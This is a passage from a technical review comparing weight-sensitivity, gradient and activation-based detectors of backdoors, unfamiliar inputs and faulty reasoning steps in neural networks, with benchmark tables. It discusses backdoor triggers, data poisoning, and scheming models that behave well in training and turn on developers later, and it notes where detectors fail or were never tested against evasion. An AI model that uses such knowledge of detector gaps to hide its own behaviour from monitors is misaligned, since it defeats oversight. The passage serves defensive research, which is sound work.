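| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
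| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The new method's main result was 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method. Much of this gap comes from consistency, since the best existing defence varied by dataset and none did well on all of them. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the new method's average correlation scored 0.500 against one attack, no better than no defence, while the offline version scored 0.998. With only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the best online version averaged 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59.

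We can't conclude much from these results about whether weights or activations provide better evidence, because none of the seven existing defences compares a new input's activations with trusted ones. Five try to remove the backdoor, for instance by pruning neurons or retraining the model. The other two, STRIP and TeCo, check whether the predicted label stays the same when the picture is blended with others or corrupted. BackdoorBench includes several detectors based on activations, such as activation clustering, SPECTRE, Beatrix and Yuan and colleagues' method based on activation gradients, but Keenan and colleagues did not test them.

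They also left out an earlier detector that changes the weights. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the weights in a network's normalisation layers by 1.5, starting with the last layers, and checks how confident the model remains in its original answer. The model tends to remain confident about triggered images but not about clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the method had an average AUROC of 0.992 over seven attacks, using only five altered copies of the model. Keenan and colleagues found that random changes to the weights instead make the model less confident in its answers to triggered inputs, so a backdoor can look robust or fragile depending on how the weights are changed.

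The choice of thresholds also favoured the detectors. For STRIP, TeCo and the new method, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating on each test, which a defender could not do without knowing which images had triggers. The defences that repair the model used their default settings. This difference doesn't affect the comparison with STRIP, the existing defence with the highest average, because its threshold was chosen in the same way as the new method's.

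A known fault in the benchmark makes little difference. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) found that BackdoorBench trained its models for two of the attacks, WaNet and BPP, without lowering the learning rate, which left them with low clean accuracy. A defence that fine-tunes such a model can raise its accuracy, and the rating then counts no loss of accuracy from the defence. These two attacks make up 8 of the 25 combinations. But the distortion was about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy in one test, and each point changes the rating by only 0.005, so the fault can't explain a gap of nearly 0.1.

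Of all the attacks, the offline version scored lowest on WaNet for three of the four datasets. This may be related to WaNet's unusually sharp landscape on clean data. The rating could also explain it, because it can't exceed (1 + initial success rate)/2, so its maximum is lower for an attack that often fails.

### When the predicted label is the same

The image benchmark does not hold the output constant either. All the attacks aimed at the same class, so every picture with a successful trigger received that label, compared with only about 10% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures. If an attack always worked, a defender who rejected every picture with that label would stop all the triggered pictures and lower clean accuracy by about 10 points, for a rating of (1 − 0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.95. On CIFAR-100, where only about 1% of clean pictures belong to the class, the rating would be 0.995.

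This rule is not a realistic competitor, because an online detector doesn't know which class the attacker has chosen. But it shows that a method could score well on the benchmark without distinguishing a real aeroplane from a frog with a trigger. Keenan and colleagues guard against one form of this problem in their offline version by ignoring the correlation between any two pictures with the same predicted label. Otherwise, two pictures could seem similar merely because a change to the weights made their shared label more or less likely.

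One experiment does compare inputs with the same label. Keenan and colleagues gave a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier a mixture of clean, triggered, adversarial and out-of-distribution pictures, and plotted them so that pictures with highly correlated losses appeared close together. The pictures grouped mainly by class, but within the attacker's target class, the clean and triggered pictures were clearly separated. A detector of abnormal reasons should find this separation, but the evidence is a plot, and there is no AUROC for that class alone.

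The quirky addition model comes closer to a measured test with equal outputs, since it answers only "True" or "False". In a plot of the correlations, the prompts grouped first by answer and then by persona. The offline version separated Bob's prompts from Alice's perfectly, but without the shift from easy to hard questions that Johnston and colleagues had used. Offline activation detectors had scored 1.000 on most of EleutherAI's tasks even with that shift, so the perfect separation is not evidence that weight sensitivity works better.

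Keenan and colleagues did not test a detector based on attribution patching either. A comparison would help show whether the new method's advantage comes from measuring local computation in general or from measuring sensitivity to the weights.

### Unfamiliar and adversarial images

To detect out-of-distribution images, Keenan and colleagues switched from recording the loss on the top label to measuring how far the probabilities across all labels moved from their original values (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A model often divides its probability among several labels when given an unfamiliar image, so the loss on the top label misses part of the response.

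They used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that separates "near" images, which resemble the training data, from "far" ones, which resemble it less. The strongest activation method overall was KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training examples in activation space. The table gives AUROCs.

| Training data and test | KNN | Mahalanobis | Weight sensitivity, online | Weight sensitivity, offline |
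|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.906 | 0.842 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.930 | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.802 | 0.587 | 0.797 | 0.769 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.824 | 0.694 | 0.811 | 0.862 |

On all four tests, the online version scored lower than KNN but higher than the Mahalanobis distance. The offline version scored higher than KNN on the far images, but it had the advantage of seeing the whole test batch. These results suggest that the near-perfect scores on backdoors do not extend to unfamiliar inputs in general. They are not necessarily evidence that the method is poor at detecting abnormal reasons, because a network may process an unfamiliar image in its usual way.

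The offline version also detected adversarial images given to a clean CIFAR-10 classifier. Its AUROC was 0.982 for PGD and 0.972 for AutoAttack, which both refine an image over many steps. It was 0.880 for FGSM, which changes the image in a single step, and 0.888 for Square, which searches without gradients. Keenan and colleagues did not run activation detectors on the same images, and in their abstract they call the evidence on adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs preliminary.

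### The trusted set and the sampler

The method needs few trusted examples. On one CIFAR-10 model with a backdoor, 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 with the class-based correlation, and using more than 250 helped little. The method also tolerated some mistakes in the trusted set. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the same trigger as the test pictures, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the average correlation and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the class-based correlation. The class-based correlation may have fallen further because the model gives all the contaminated pictures the same label, so they make up a much larger share of that class than of the whole set. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference.

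It is less clear how to choose β, γ and the step size. Keenan and colleagues used γ = 10,000 for backdoors in images, 50,000 for language models and 1,000 for out-of-distribution images. When they varied the settings on one image model, performance was stable over a wide range. But Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody rigorously understands how to choose β and γ, which are part of the definition of what the method measures. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses a similar sampler and still tunes it by checking plots of the loss for spikes, drift or disagreement between runs. A defender can make these checks with trusted data alone.

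Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the detector since Keenan and colleagues released the work in April 2026. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the same correlation between losses, but to study how training examples affect a model's behaviour. Keenan and colleagues did not test the detector on a model trained to evade this particular score, although the conference summary describes the detector as free of assumptions that attackers could exploit.

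### A cheap detector first

The main practical obstacle is computing time, because the model has to process every input again after each change to the weights. On an H100, a data-centre chip, Keenan and colleagues needed about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B, while the activation detectors needed about 0.1 seconds. Llama 3.1 8B took 26 seconds per prompt. The image classifiers took 0.12 seconds per picture, and reducing the steps from 2,000 to 250 would cut this to about 0.015 seconds with little loss of performance.

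The figures for language models are averages over a batch of 939 prompts that shared the same series of weight changes. A defender who receives prompts one at a time would have to repeat the series for each prompt or store the altered weights. If every weight changes, storing 1,000 copies of a model with 2 billion weights takes 4 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

Because their method is slow, Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only on inputs that an activation detector has already flagged. Testing 10,000 prompts on Gemma with this method alone would take about 33 hours on one chip. If an activation detector first flagged 5% of them, the two stages together would take about two hours.

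The second stage examines only the inputs that the first stage flags, so this arrangement saves the least time on backdoors that the first stage detects poorly, which are also the ones that most need the second stage. On the biography test, TED had an AUROC of 0.761. If its scores for normal and triggered prompts had bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, TED would have to flag about 74% of the normal prompts to catch 95% of the triggered ones. Under the same assumption, the Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 0.554, would have to flag about 93% of the normal prompts.

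## Do gradient scores beat feature scores at detecting unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers have compared gradients with activations far more often on unfamiliar images than on backdoors. In the standard test, they train a classifier on one set of images, such as CIFAR-10. The detector then has to separate test images in that set from images in another, such as house numbers or textures. OpenOOD labels the second set near or far according to how closely it resembles the first. Besides AUROC, most papers report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

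A detector gets credit for flagging any image from the second set, even if the network processes that image in its usual way. For example, a network that has learned only about cats may process dogs the same way. The test also doesn't hold the output constant. Classifiers tend to be less confident about unfamiliar images, so a detector can do well using only the output probabilities. A gradient score that does well may therefore be measuring little more than confidence.

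### GradNorm

The best-known gradient score is GradNorm, which Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, built from the gradient of a loss with respect to the network's weights, not its input or activations. For a model that gives C classes the probabilities p₁ to p_C, the loss is

D = −(1/C) Σⱼ log pⱼ − log C.

This loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between equal class probabilities and the model's predicted probabilities. It is 0 when the model gives every class the same probability, and it grows as the model becomes more confident. Huang and colleagues expected familiar images to produce larger gradients because the model is more confident about them. Lee and AlRegib, who had used the same loss in 2020, expected unfamiliar images to produce larger gradients because a network should need larger changes to learn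 them.

GradNorm worked best with only the last layer's weights, and there the gradient has a simple form. The last layer computes the logits as f = Wᵀh + b, where h is the vector of activations entering it. The derivative of D with respect to logit fⱼ is pⱼ − 1/C, and fⱼ changes with the weight W_ij at the rate hᵢ, so

∂D/∂W_ij = hᵢ(pⱼ − 1/C).

GradNorm adds up the absolute values of all these entries. The sum splits into two factors:

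S = (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) × (Σⱼ |pⱼ − 1/C|).

The first factor is the size of the activation vector h, and the second measures how far the output probabilities are from equal. Suppose h = (2, 1) and the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The factors are 3 and 0.93, so the score, which is their product, is 2.8. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the second factor would be 0.13 and the score 0.4, so the image would look much less familiar. Neither factor needs a backward pass to compute.

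On a network trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.863 over four sets of unfamiliar images. The energy score had 0.827. It uses only the logits, combining them as log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), which is high when at least one logit is high. The Mahalanobis distance had 0.620, perhaps because it is hard to fit Gaussians to so many classes. Huang and colleagues also tested each of GradNorm's factors alone. Activation size scored 0.747 and the output factor 0.817, both lower than their product.

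Including more of the network made the score worse. The AUROC was 0.811 with the gradients for all the weights and 0.764 with those for the first block of layers. Larger models also did worse. Tripling the width of the same architecture reduced the AUROC from 0.846 to 0.789.

### Whether the gradient adds anything

If GradNorm is a product of two quantities from the forward pass, its success may have nothing to do with gradients. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) tested this by comparing gradient scores with scores built directly from those two quantities.

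The first experiments used three small datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10), with each in turn as the familiar set and the other two as unfamiliar. Over the six pairs, GradNorm averaged 0.906, while its output factor alone averaged 0.935. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, however, GradNorm scored 0.995 and the output factor scored 0.948.

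On ImageNet, activation size did help. The output factor alone scored 0.816, while GradNorm, which also uses activation size, scored 0.864. But Igoe and colleagues got 0.879 without gradients by multiplying activation size by the energy score, and this product beat GradNorm on all four sets of unfamiliar images.

Igoe and colleagues also found evidence against Lee and AlRegib's explanation that unfamiliar images produce distinctive gradients because the network would have to learn new features. If that were right, gradients from the earlier layers, which extract features, should help detect unfamiliar images. One objection to testing this with the usual loss is that it concerns a single image, so the network could reduce it without learning anything general. Igoe and colleagues therefore added a training image from each class to the loss, so that reducing it would require a classifier that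 still worked. Gradients from the whole network then scored 0.787, compared with 0.925 for those from the last layer alone.

Igoe and colleagues conclude that gradients may contain useful information, but that any information the earlier methods used was easier to get in other ways. For GradNorm, the factorisation makes this hard to dispute. If two images have identical output probabilities, the second factor is the same for both, and GradNorm ranks them by activation size alone. GradNorm is therefore only an activation score, and not a very good one, in the case that matters most for detecting abnormal reasons. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) lists GradNorm among the feature-based methods.

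### Gradients further inside the network

The last layer is a poor place to look for differences in local computation. It is linear, so the logits respond to its incoming activations in the same way for every image. In earlier layers, the response depends on which units are active, so gradients there could reveal more.

*GAIA* (2023) uses gradients with respect to activations. It builds on the observation that attribution maps for unfamiliar images tend to scatter credit over much of the picture. For each channel of each layer, one version, GAIA-Z, finds the share of positions where the gradient of the predicted class's score is not zero. It then squares these shares, adds them up and takes the square root. Two channels with shares of 0.25 give a score of 0.35, and two with shares of 0.75 give 1.06. Unfamiliar images had far fewer zero gradients than familiar ones and therefore higher scores.

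In a ReLU network, an activation's gradient is exactly zero if every path from it to the output passes through a unit that is off. GAIA-Z is therefore a rough measure of how much of the network could influence the answer. It needs trusted examples only to set a threshold.

The second version, GAIA-A, averages the gradients in each channel, as Grad-CAM does, and separates them into two parts. The inner part measures how the last layer's feature maps respond to earlier ones, and the output part measures how the class probabilities respond to the last layer's maps. GAIA-A divides the inner part by the square root of the output part. It reached an AUROC of 0.919 on ImageNet.

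The inner part alone scored 0.846, the same as KNN on that network. This score is better evidence for local computation than any of GradNorm's results, because the inner part does not use the class probabilities. The output part alone scored 0.845, so much of GAIA-A's advantage comes from combining the two.

A detector can also compare local computation without calculating gradients. In a ReLU network, the on/off pattern of the units identifies the linear region that an input falls in, and therefore the Jacobian. *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that stores these patterns for the training images. It measures a new image's distance from them by counting the bits that differ between its pattern and the nearest stored one. If the new pattern is 1011 and the nearest stored pattern is 1001,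 the distance is 1.

A complete pattern would be too long for an image network, so the method keeps one bit per channel, set to 1 if the channel's highest activation exceeds a chosen percentile. The shorter pattern makes the method fast, at 8 milliseconds per image on one network compared with 217 for the Mahalanobis distance. But it doesn't record which individual units are on, so it no longer determines the Jacobian, and the method is in practice a coarse activation detector inspired by local computation.

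Olber and colleagues tested the patterns on 308 combinations of three datasets: one to train the classifier, a second to provide unfamiliar images for tuning the detector, and a third to test it. The third set matters because a detector tuned on one kind of unfamiliar image may fail on another. The patterns had the highest average AUROC on both networks, but on one network they led the next method by only 0.001. Olber and colleagues had picked the configurations for this comparison based on their accuracy on the same tests, which could easily explain a lead that small.

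### Directions that familiar gradients share

GradNorm reduces a gradient to its size, and GAIA reduces it to its number of zeros. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compares the gradient's direction with the directions of gradients from training images. It uses gradients with respect to the weights, normally only the weights of the last hidden layer.

The method relies on a regularity called neural tangent kernel alignment. The neural tangent kernel is a table of the dot products between the weight gradients of every pair of inputs. In well-trained classifiers, the entries are large for two images of the same class and small for images of different classes. The gradients of familiar images therefore lie close to a low-dimensional space spanned by the average gradient of each class. With 100 classes, this space has at most 100 dimensions, however many weights the network has.

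GradPCA finds the main directions of this space from the class averages. For a new image with gradient g, it subtracts the overall average ḡ and calculates

s = ‖P(g − ḡ)‖ / ‖g − ḡ‖,

where P keeps only the part that lies in the familiar space. If that space were the horizontal axis and g − ḡ were (3, 4), the score would be 3/5 = 0.6. A familiar image should score close to 1.

Seleznova and colleagues prove that, under a mild continuity condition, an input must be unfamiliar if any part of its gradient lies outside the true familiar space. A defender has to estimate that space, so the researchers also derive a threshold that allows for error in the estimated covariance. The guarantee no longer holds once that error reaches a third of the smallest nonzero variance in the true covariance. The test also misses unfamiliar images whose gradients lie inside the familiar space.

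The theorem holds for any set of features, including activations, so it doesn't by itself favour gradients. Seleznova and colleagues argue that gradients have so many more dimensions that an unfamiliar input's gradients are much less likely to resemble those of familiar inputs, whether by accident or because an attacker designed the input that way. However, the activations entering a layer determine the gradients for that layer's weights, so an attacker who copied those activations would copy the gradients too. In their own test on a pretrained CIFAR-100 model, GradPCA scored 0.940, while a similar method that used activations scored 0.954.

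### Removing the most sensitive features

Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, use the gradient to choose which features to remove from the calculation. They suspect that unfamiliar images get high class scores from a few features that happen to be strongly active, while familiar images have support from many. Their method calculates the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to a late layer's features, sets the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero, and recalculates the energy score. To avoid another forward pass, it estimates the new logits with attribution patching's linear formula, using a replacement value of zero.

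Suppose two images both give the predicted class a logit of 10, and in each the feature with the largest gradient has a gradient of 2. If that feature's activation is 4 in the first image, removing it lowers the estimated logit to 10 − 2 × 4 = 2. If its activation is 0.5 in the second, the estimated logit falls only to 9. The method would accept the second image much more readily, so it can separate inputs with equal outputs, which the energy score alone cannot do.

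Whether the method uses local computation depends on the layer. If the features feed directly into the logits, the gradient of a class's logit is that class's weights, so the method removes the same features for every image with that predicted label. The choice of features can reflect how the network is processing a particular image only in an earlier layer.

### The scores side by side

The table compares the average AUROCs of these methods with those of the standard scores on the same networks and images. Olber and colleagues did not test KNN on network activations.

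| Method | Training images and network | Method's AUROC | KNN | Mahalanobis | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | ImageNet, BiT-S ResNet | 0.863 | 0.846 | 0.620 | 0.827 |
| GAIA-A | ImageNet, BiT-S ResNet | 0.919 | 0.846 | 0.620 | 0.827 |
| GAIA-Z | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.993 | 0.950 | 0.907 | 0.922 |
| GAIA-Z | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.949 | 0.763 | 0.762 | 0.742 |
| Binary patterns | Six datasets, VGG-16 | 0.914 | – | 0.884 | 0.815 |
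| Binary patterns | Six datasets, ResNet-50 | 0.857 | – | 0.846 | 0.825 |
| GradPCA | CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet | 0.940 | 0.922 | 0.907 | 0.855 |
| Gradient Short-Circuit | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.892 | 0.946 |
| Gradient Short-Circuit | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.936 | 0.887 | 0.827 | 0.812 |

Some methods with similar AUROCs have very different error rates. On CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z's AUROC is only 0.04 above KNN's, but at the usual threshold it accepts 3% of unfamiliar images, compared with 33% for KNN.

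Every method in the first column does better, but most of these results come from the papers that introduced the methods, and the methods do much worse in other people's tests. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.967 on a ResNet-20 in Huang and colleagues' tests, but 0.761 on a ResNet-34 in *GAIA*'s. GAIA-Z scored 0.949 on CIFAR-100 in its own paper, but 0.640 on Seleznova and colleagues' pretrained network. On that network, it scored 0.464 on pictures of places, slightly worse than guessing.

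The table also leaves out some stronger activation methods. *GAIA* reports an AUROC of 0.934 on ImageNet for ASH, which removes the weaker activations in a layer and adjusts the rest before calculating the energy score. That is higher than either version of GAIA, although ASH needed careful tuning. None of these comparisons includes Müller and Hein's corrected Mahalanobis distance, so the fault they fixed may explain some of the gap between gradient scores and Mahalanobis distance.

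### Which family leads on the benchmarks

OpenOOD, the standard benchmark on which weight sensitivity mostly trailed KNN, reports near and far tests separately because a method can lead on one and not the other. The leading methods on ImageNet mostly reshape activations. SCALE multiplies an image's activations by a factor calculated from those activations and then uses the energy score, while ISH applies a similar idea during training. For a ResNet-50, HyperAI's *Out Of Distribution Detection On Near Ood* lists ISH first with 0.840 and SCALE second with 0.814. On far images, HyperAI's *Out Of Distribution Detection On Far Ood* lists ISH at 0.968 and SCALE at 0.965. Each list has only these two entries, both from the same paper, so the order shows little about other families of methods.

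A broader picture comes from Wizwand, a website that collects published results. In mid-2026, Wizwand's *far ood detection* had ASH in first place on a 200-class version of ImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.939. On near images, Wizwand's *near ood detection* had three different kinds of leader:

- On CIFAR-10, it was outlier exposure, with 0.948. This method trains the classifier to be unsure about a sample of unfamiliar images, so it has information that the other methods lack.
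- On the 200-class ImageNet, it was RankOOD, with 0.853, which uses the order in which a model ranks the classes.
- On CIFAR-100, it was NAC-UE, with 0.898.

NAC-UE is the closest of these to a gradient method. In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) describe each neuron by its output and its influence on the model's decision, then check whether the training images produced similar states. They reported that it beat 21 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The 0.898 figure needs some caution because it is almost 0.1 above KNN's score in Keenan and colleagues' OpenOOD test, and Wizwand's list doesn't show whether the conditions were the same. Still, the strongest evidence for local computation on these lists comes from a method that combines it with activations.

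Architecture and training matter at least as much as the choice between gradients and activations. *GAIA* reports weaker performance on vision transformers, which are image models built like language models, and attributes this to how they encode position. Their smooth activation functions also make gradients rarely exactly zero, which is another problem for GAIA-Z.

Seleznova and colleagues compared networks pretrained on a large general collection of images with similar networks trained only on the task. Both kinds had about the same accuracy on familiar images. GradPCA, KNN and the Mahalanobis distance, which compare an input with familiar examples, tended to do best on the pretrained networks. Energy and GAIA, which look for signs of trouble such as low confidence or dense gradients, came closer to the best methods on the networks without pretraining. Each group of detectors includes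 both gradient and non-gradient methods, so a defender choosing a detector may benefit more from knowing whether the network is pretrained than from knowing whether the detector uses gradients.

Near images are also difficult for gradient methods. On one network, GAIA-Z's score fell to 0.734 on Tiny ImageNet, which OpenOOD counts as near for CIFAR-100, while KNN scored 0.829. On a ResNet-34, GAIA-Z scored higher than KNN, at 0.892 compared with 0.822.

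### Errors that a better score may not remove

Li and colleagues argue that no score built on an ordinary classifier can solve the problem, because training does not require the classifier to represent the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as in their example of a classifier for cats and dogs. A distance between activations measures how unusual the features are, and the output probabilities measure how uncertain the label is, but neither measures whether the image comes from an unfamiliar source.

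To measure how much of the error was unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the last hidden layer's activations for familiar images from those for unfamiliar ones. The oracle learns from labelled unfamiliar images, which a real detector never has, so they treat its score as a proxy for the best that any activation method could achieve. On four ImageNet models, even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images.

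This argument applies fully to GradNorm. If a photo of a dog and a photo of a cat produce the same activations in the last hidden layer, they also produce the same logits and the same last-layer gradient. GAIA and GradPCA can avoid this problem because they also depend on earlier layers, where the two images may still differ, but an activation detector can use those layers too.

The oracle is not a strict limit, however, because it is linear and gradient scores are not. Suppose a feature is either 3 or −3 on familiar images and always 0 on unfamiliar ones. No linear rule on that feature separates the two groups, but a threshold on its absolute value separates them perfectly. GradNorm's first factor is a sum of absolute values, so in principle it could beat the oracle. A non-linear score, with or without gradients, may therefore reduce some of the error that Li and colleagues call irreducible.

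A second source of error is that most directions in activation space are irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance with only the number of principal components that worked best for each unfamiliar set, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the components that helped with one set hurt performance on others, so a defender who doesn't know which kind of unfamiliar input to expect cannot choose them in advance.

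Gradients provide a way to choose features, but favouring those that affect the output can be a mistake when the aim is to find unfamiliar images. Suppose a network that distinguishes cars from trucks has a feature that responds to fur but has no effect on the output. Activity in that feature would be an excellent sign that a picture shows a dog, and an activation detector could use it, but gradient times activation would give the feature a score of zero.

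Scores based on the output do not distinguish doubt about the label from unfamiliarity, and GradNorm has the same flaw because its second factor depends on the output probabilities. In a classifier with two classes, a familiar but ambiguous picture may have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. The factor is then 0, so the picture gets the lowest possible GradNorm score, whatever its activations. An unfamiliar picture, such as an aeroplane that the classifier labels a dog with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, gets a factor of 0.98 and may be wrongly judged familiar.

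Jaziri and colleagues prove that for nearly any rule that turns an input into one number, including every score in this section, different distributions of inputs can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. Their proof takes familiar inputs with equal scores and makes some more common and others rarer, so the new distributions contain only inputs that were already possible. This shows that a single score can miss a change in how often familiar inputs appear, but it doesn't show that the score must miss unfamiliar inputs.

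In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance, the energy score and a third detector all separated familiar images from altered photographs, handwritten digits and butterflies. But the scores for these different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily, so a high score gave little indication of which kind the detector had found.

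## Can either kind of detector separate mechanisms that nobody planted?

A detector that catches a backdoor may be responding only to the trigger's odd appearance, because in most tests every abnormal input contains the trigger and no normal input does.

One control is to run the same detector on the same pictures with a network that has no backdoor. The checkerboard triggers nothing in that network, so if the detector still succeeds, it is responding to how the checkerboard looks. If the AUROC were 0.95 on the backdoored network and 0.90 on the clean one, the backdoor would have contributed little. The test in which Beatrix flagged harmless pictures with a trigger added came close to this control. The control isn't perfect, because training in a backdoor makes the network amplify the trigger, so a detector could do better on the backdoored network and still be responding only to the trigger's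 presence. The names in the Alice and Bob prompts pose the same problem.

Planted backdoors also differ from the cases that worry safety researchers. Erik Jenner and colleagues point out that an attacker who poisons the data trains the model to behave badly. A scheming model, which behaves well in training so that it can act against its developers later, would show its bad behaviour only after training. Fine-tuning on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, but it makes no sense against a scheming model, because the model's ordinary training data were already "trusted" in the same way.

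### One behaviour with two natural causes

In ARC's 2022 post, Christiano proposes an alternative that uses behaviour ordinary models already have. The researcher picks a behaviour X that a language model can produce through either of two mechanisms, A and B. The researcher gives the detector many cases in which A produced X, and the detector has to separate new cases in which A produced X from cases in which B did.

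In one example, X is answering "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. The model may answer "yes" because it rates the first statement (A) as true or because it rates the second (B) as true. The reason should be A for the pair "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Spain", and B for the pair "Paris is in Spain" and "Rome is in Italy". If t₁ and t₂ measure how true the model rates each statement, it could compute the answer as max(t₁, t₂), as in the toy network of wings and checkerboards. In principle, both activations and gradients could distinguish the two reasons.

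In another example, a model writes that one event happened at 12:03 pm and a second at 12:04 pm. It may write 12:04 because the second event came a minute later, or because somebody had scheduled it for almost exactly 24 hours later. These cases are harder to label. If the story includes the words "the next day", the researcher can be fairly sure of the reason, but a detector can look for those words. Without such a clue in the story, the researcher has no label.

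Christiano called backdoors "much more artificial" than the distinctions that ultimately matter, and Jenner and colleagues later asked for a benchmark of natural mechanisms. Nobody appears to have published one that compares activations with local computation, so the available evidence comes from studies with other aims.

### Inputs that depend on different weights

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) tested whether sensitivity to the weights can separate two tasks within one network. The loss kernel is a table of the covariances between inputs' losses as the weights vary. Keenan and colleagues use the same measure in their detector and cite this work as evidence that the measure reflects which circuits an input relies on.

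The theory covers an ideal case. Suppose one set of weights, w_A, handles addition and a separate set, w_B, handles division. The total loss is then L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B), and the sampling probability splits into two factors:

exp(−β(L_A + L_B)) = exp(−βL_A) × exp(−βL_B).

The term that keeps the weights near their trained values also splits into one part for w_A and one for w_B, so the two vary independently. The loss on an addition therefore has zero covariance with the loss on a division. Adam and colleagues concede that real networks may not keep their mechanisms in separate weights, since one component often serves several purposes.

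The experiment used a two-layer transformer trained to do modular addition and division, both modulo 97. The kernel was computed for 10,000 inputs, half from each task. Covariances were close to zero between tasks and much larger within a task. A plot of the correlations showed a cluster for each task, and a single axis derived from the changes in loss separated the tasks with an AUROC of 0.931.

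However, the two tasks used different symbols for their numbers, in both the problems and the answers, so the first symbol was enough to tell an addition from a division. The network may well have learned two circuits, but the researchers did not understand its workings well enough to confirm this.

Divisions of zero formed a small third cluster, which is harder to attribute to the symbols because other divisions used the same ones. Zero divided by any other number is zero, so the network can answer without dividing. But these inputs also share their first number and their answer, which might be enough to group them.

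A shared answer can strongly affect this measure even when there are no learned mechanisms to compare. Adam and colleagues recovered inputs' labels perfectly after only ten sampling steps on an untrained network.

The measure also depends on γ, the setting that keeps the weights near their trained values. On Inception-v1, a classifier of ordinary photographs, a low γ of 100 produced strong correlations between pictures with similar colours. With γ at 1,300, colour mattered much less and the correlations followed categories such as dogs and birds. A defender's choice of γ therefore partly determines which kind of similarity counts as normal.

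Another experiment by Adam and colleagues comes closer to testing a hidden mechanism. They gave 1,000 training images wrong labels, which the classifier had to memorise because the pictures' ordinary features did not support them. As the weights varied, the variance of the loss averaged 2.14 for these images and 1.11 for the others, and this variance identified the mislabelled images with an AUROC of 0.958. Nothing was added to the pictures to mark them out, but a second classifier trained on clean data could have exposed many of them because its predictions would have differed from the wrong labels. Adam and colleagues also did not compare the variance with the ordinary loss, which may itself be higher on memorised images.

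None of these experiments included an activation detector. Adam and colleagues identify the relation between similar activations and shared sensitivity to the weights as a key open question.

### Graphs of a model's reasoning

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) compared attributions with activations more directly in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems in written steps and tried to tell which steps were wrong. They call their method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV).

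CRV first replaces each of the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP using a dictionary of 131,072 features, at most 128 of which are active for any token. At the last token of a reasoning step, CRV works back from the most likely next tokens to estimate how much each active feature and input token contributed, directly or through later features. This produces an attribution graph whose nodes are tokens, features and outputs, and whose weighted arrows show the contributions.

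The method then keeps only the most influential parts of the graph, enough to account for about 80% of the influence on the output. It summarises them as a list of numbers, including the count of active features, their average strength and influence, their distribution over the layers, and the density of the arrows. For example, five nodes allow 5 × 4 = 20 possible arrows, so a graph with four arrows has a density of 0.2. A classifier learns from labelled examples which lists go with wrong steps.

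The table gives AUROCs for three kinds of problem. The word problems come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

| Method | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from the output | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Best score from changes in activations across layers | 0.536 | 0.694 | 0.565 |
| Best trained probe on activations | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

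CRV did best on all three, but to catch 95% of the arithmetic mistakes, it had to flag 37% of the correct steps. Because only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, that means about 32 false alarms for every mistake caught. Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as a scientific instrument that needs too much computation for everyday use.

The table's comparison of local computation with activations is imperfect, because CRV's list also includes activation strengths and output probabilities. On arithmetic, removing the numbers for activation strength and influence lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.883, while removing those that describe the pattern of arrows lowered it only to 0.909. Much of CRV's advantage could therefore come from describing activations with transcoder features. The comparison did not include a probe on those features alone, which would have tested this.

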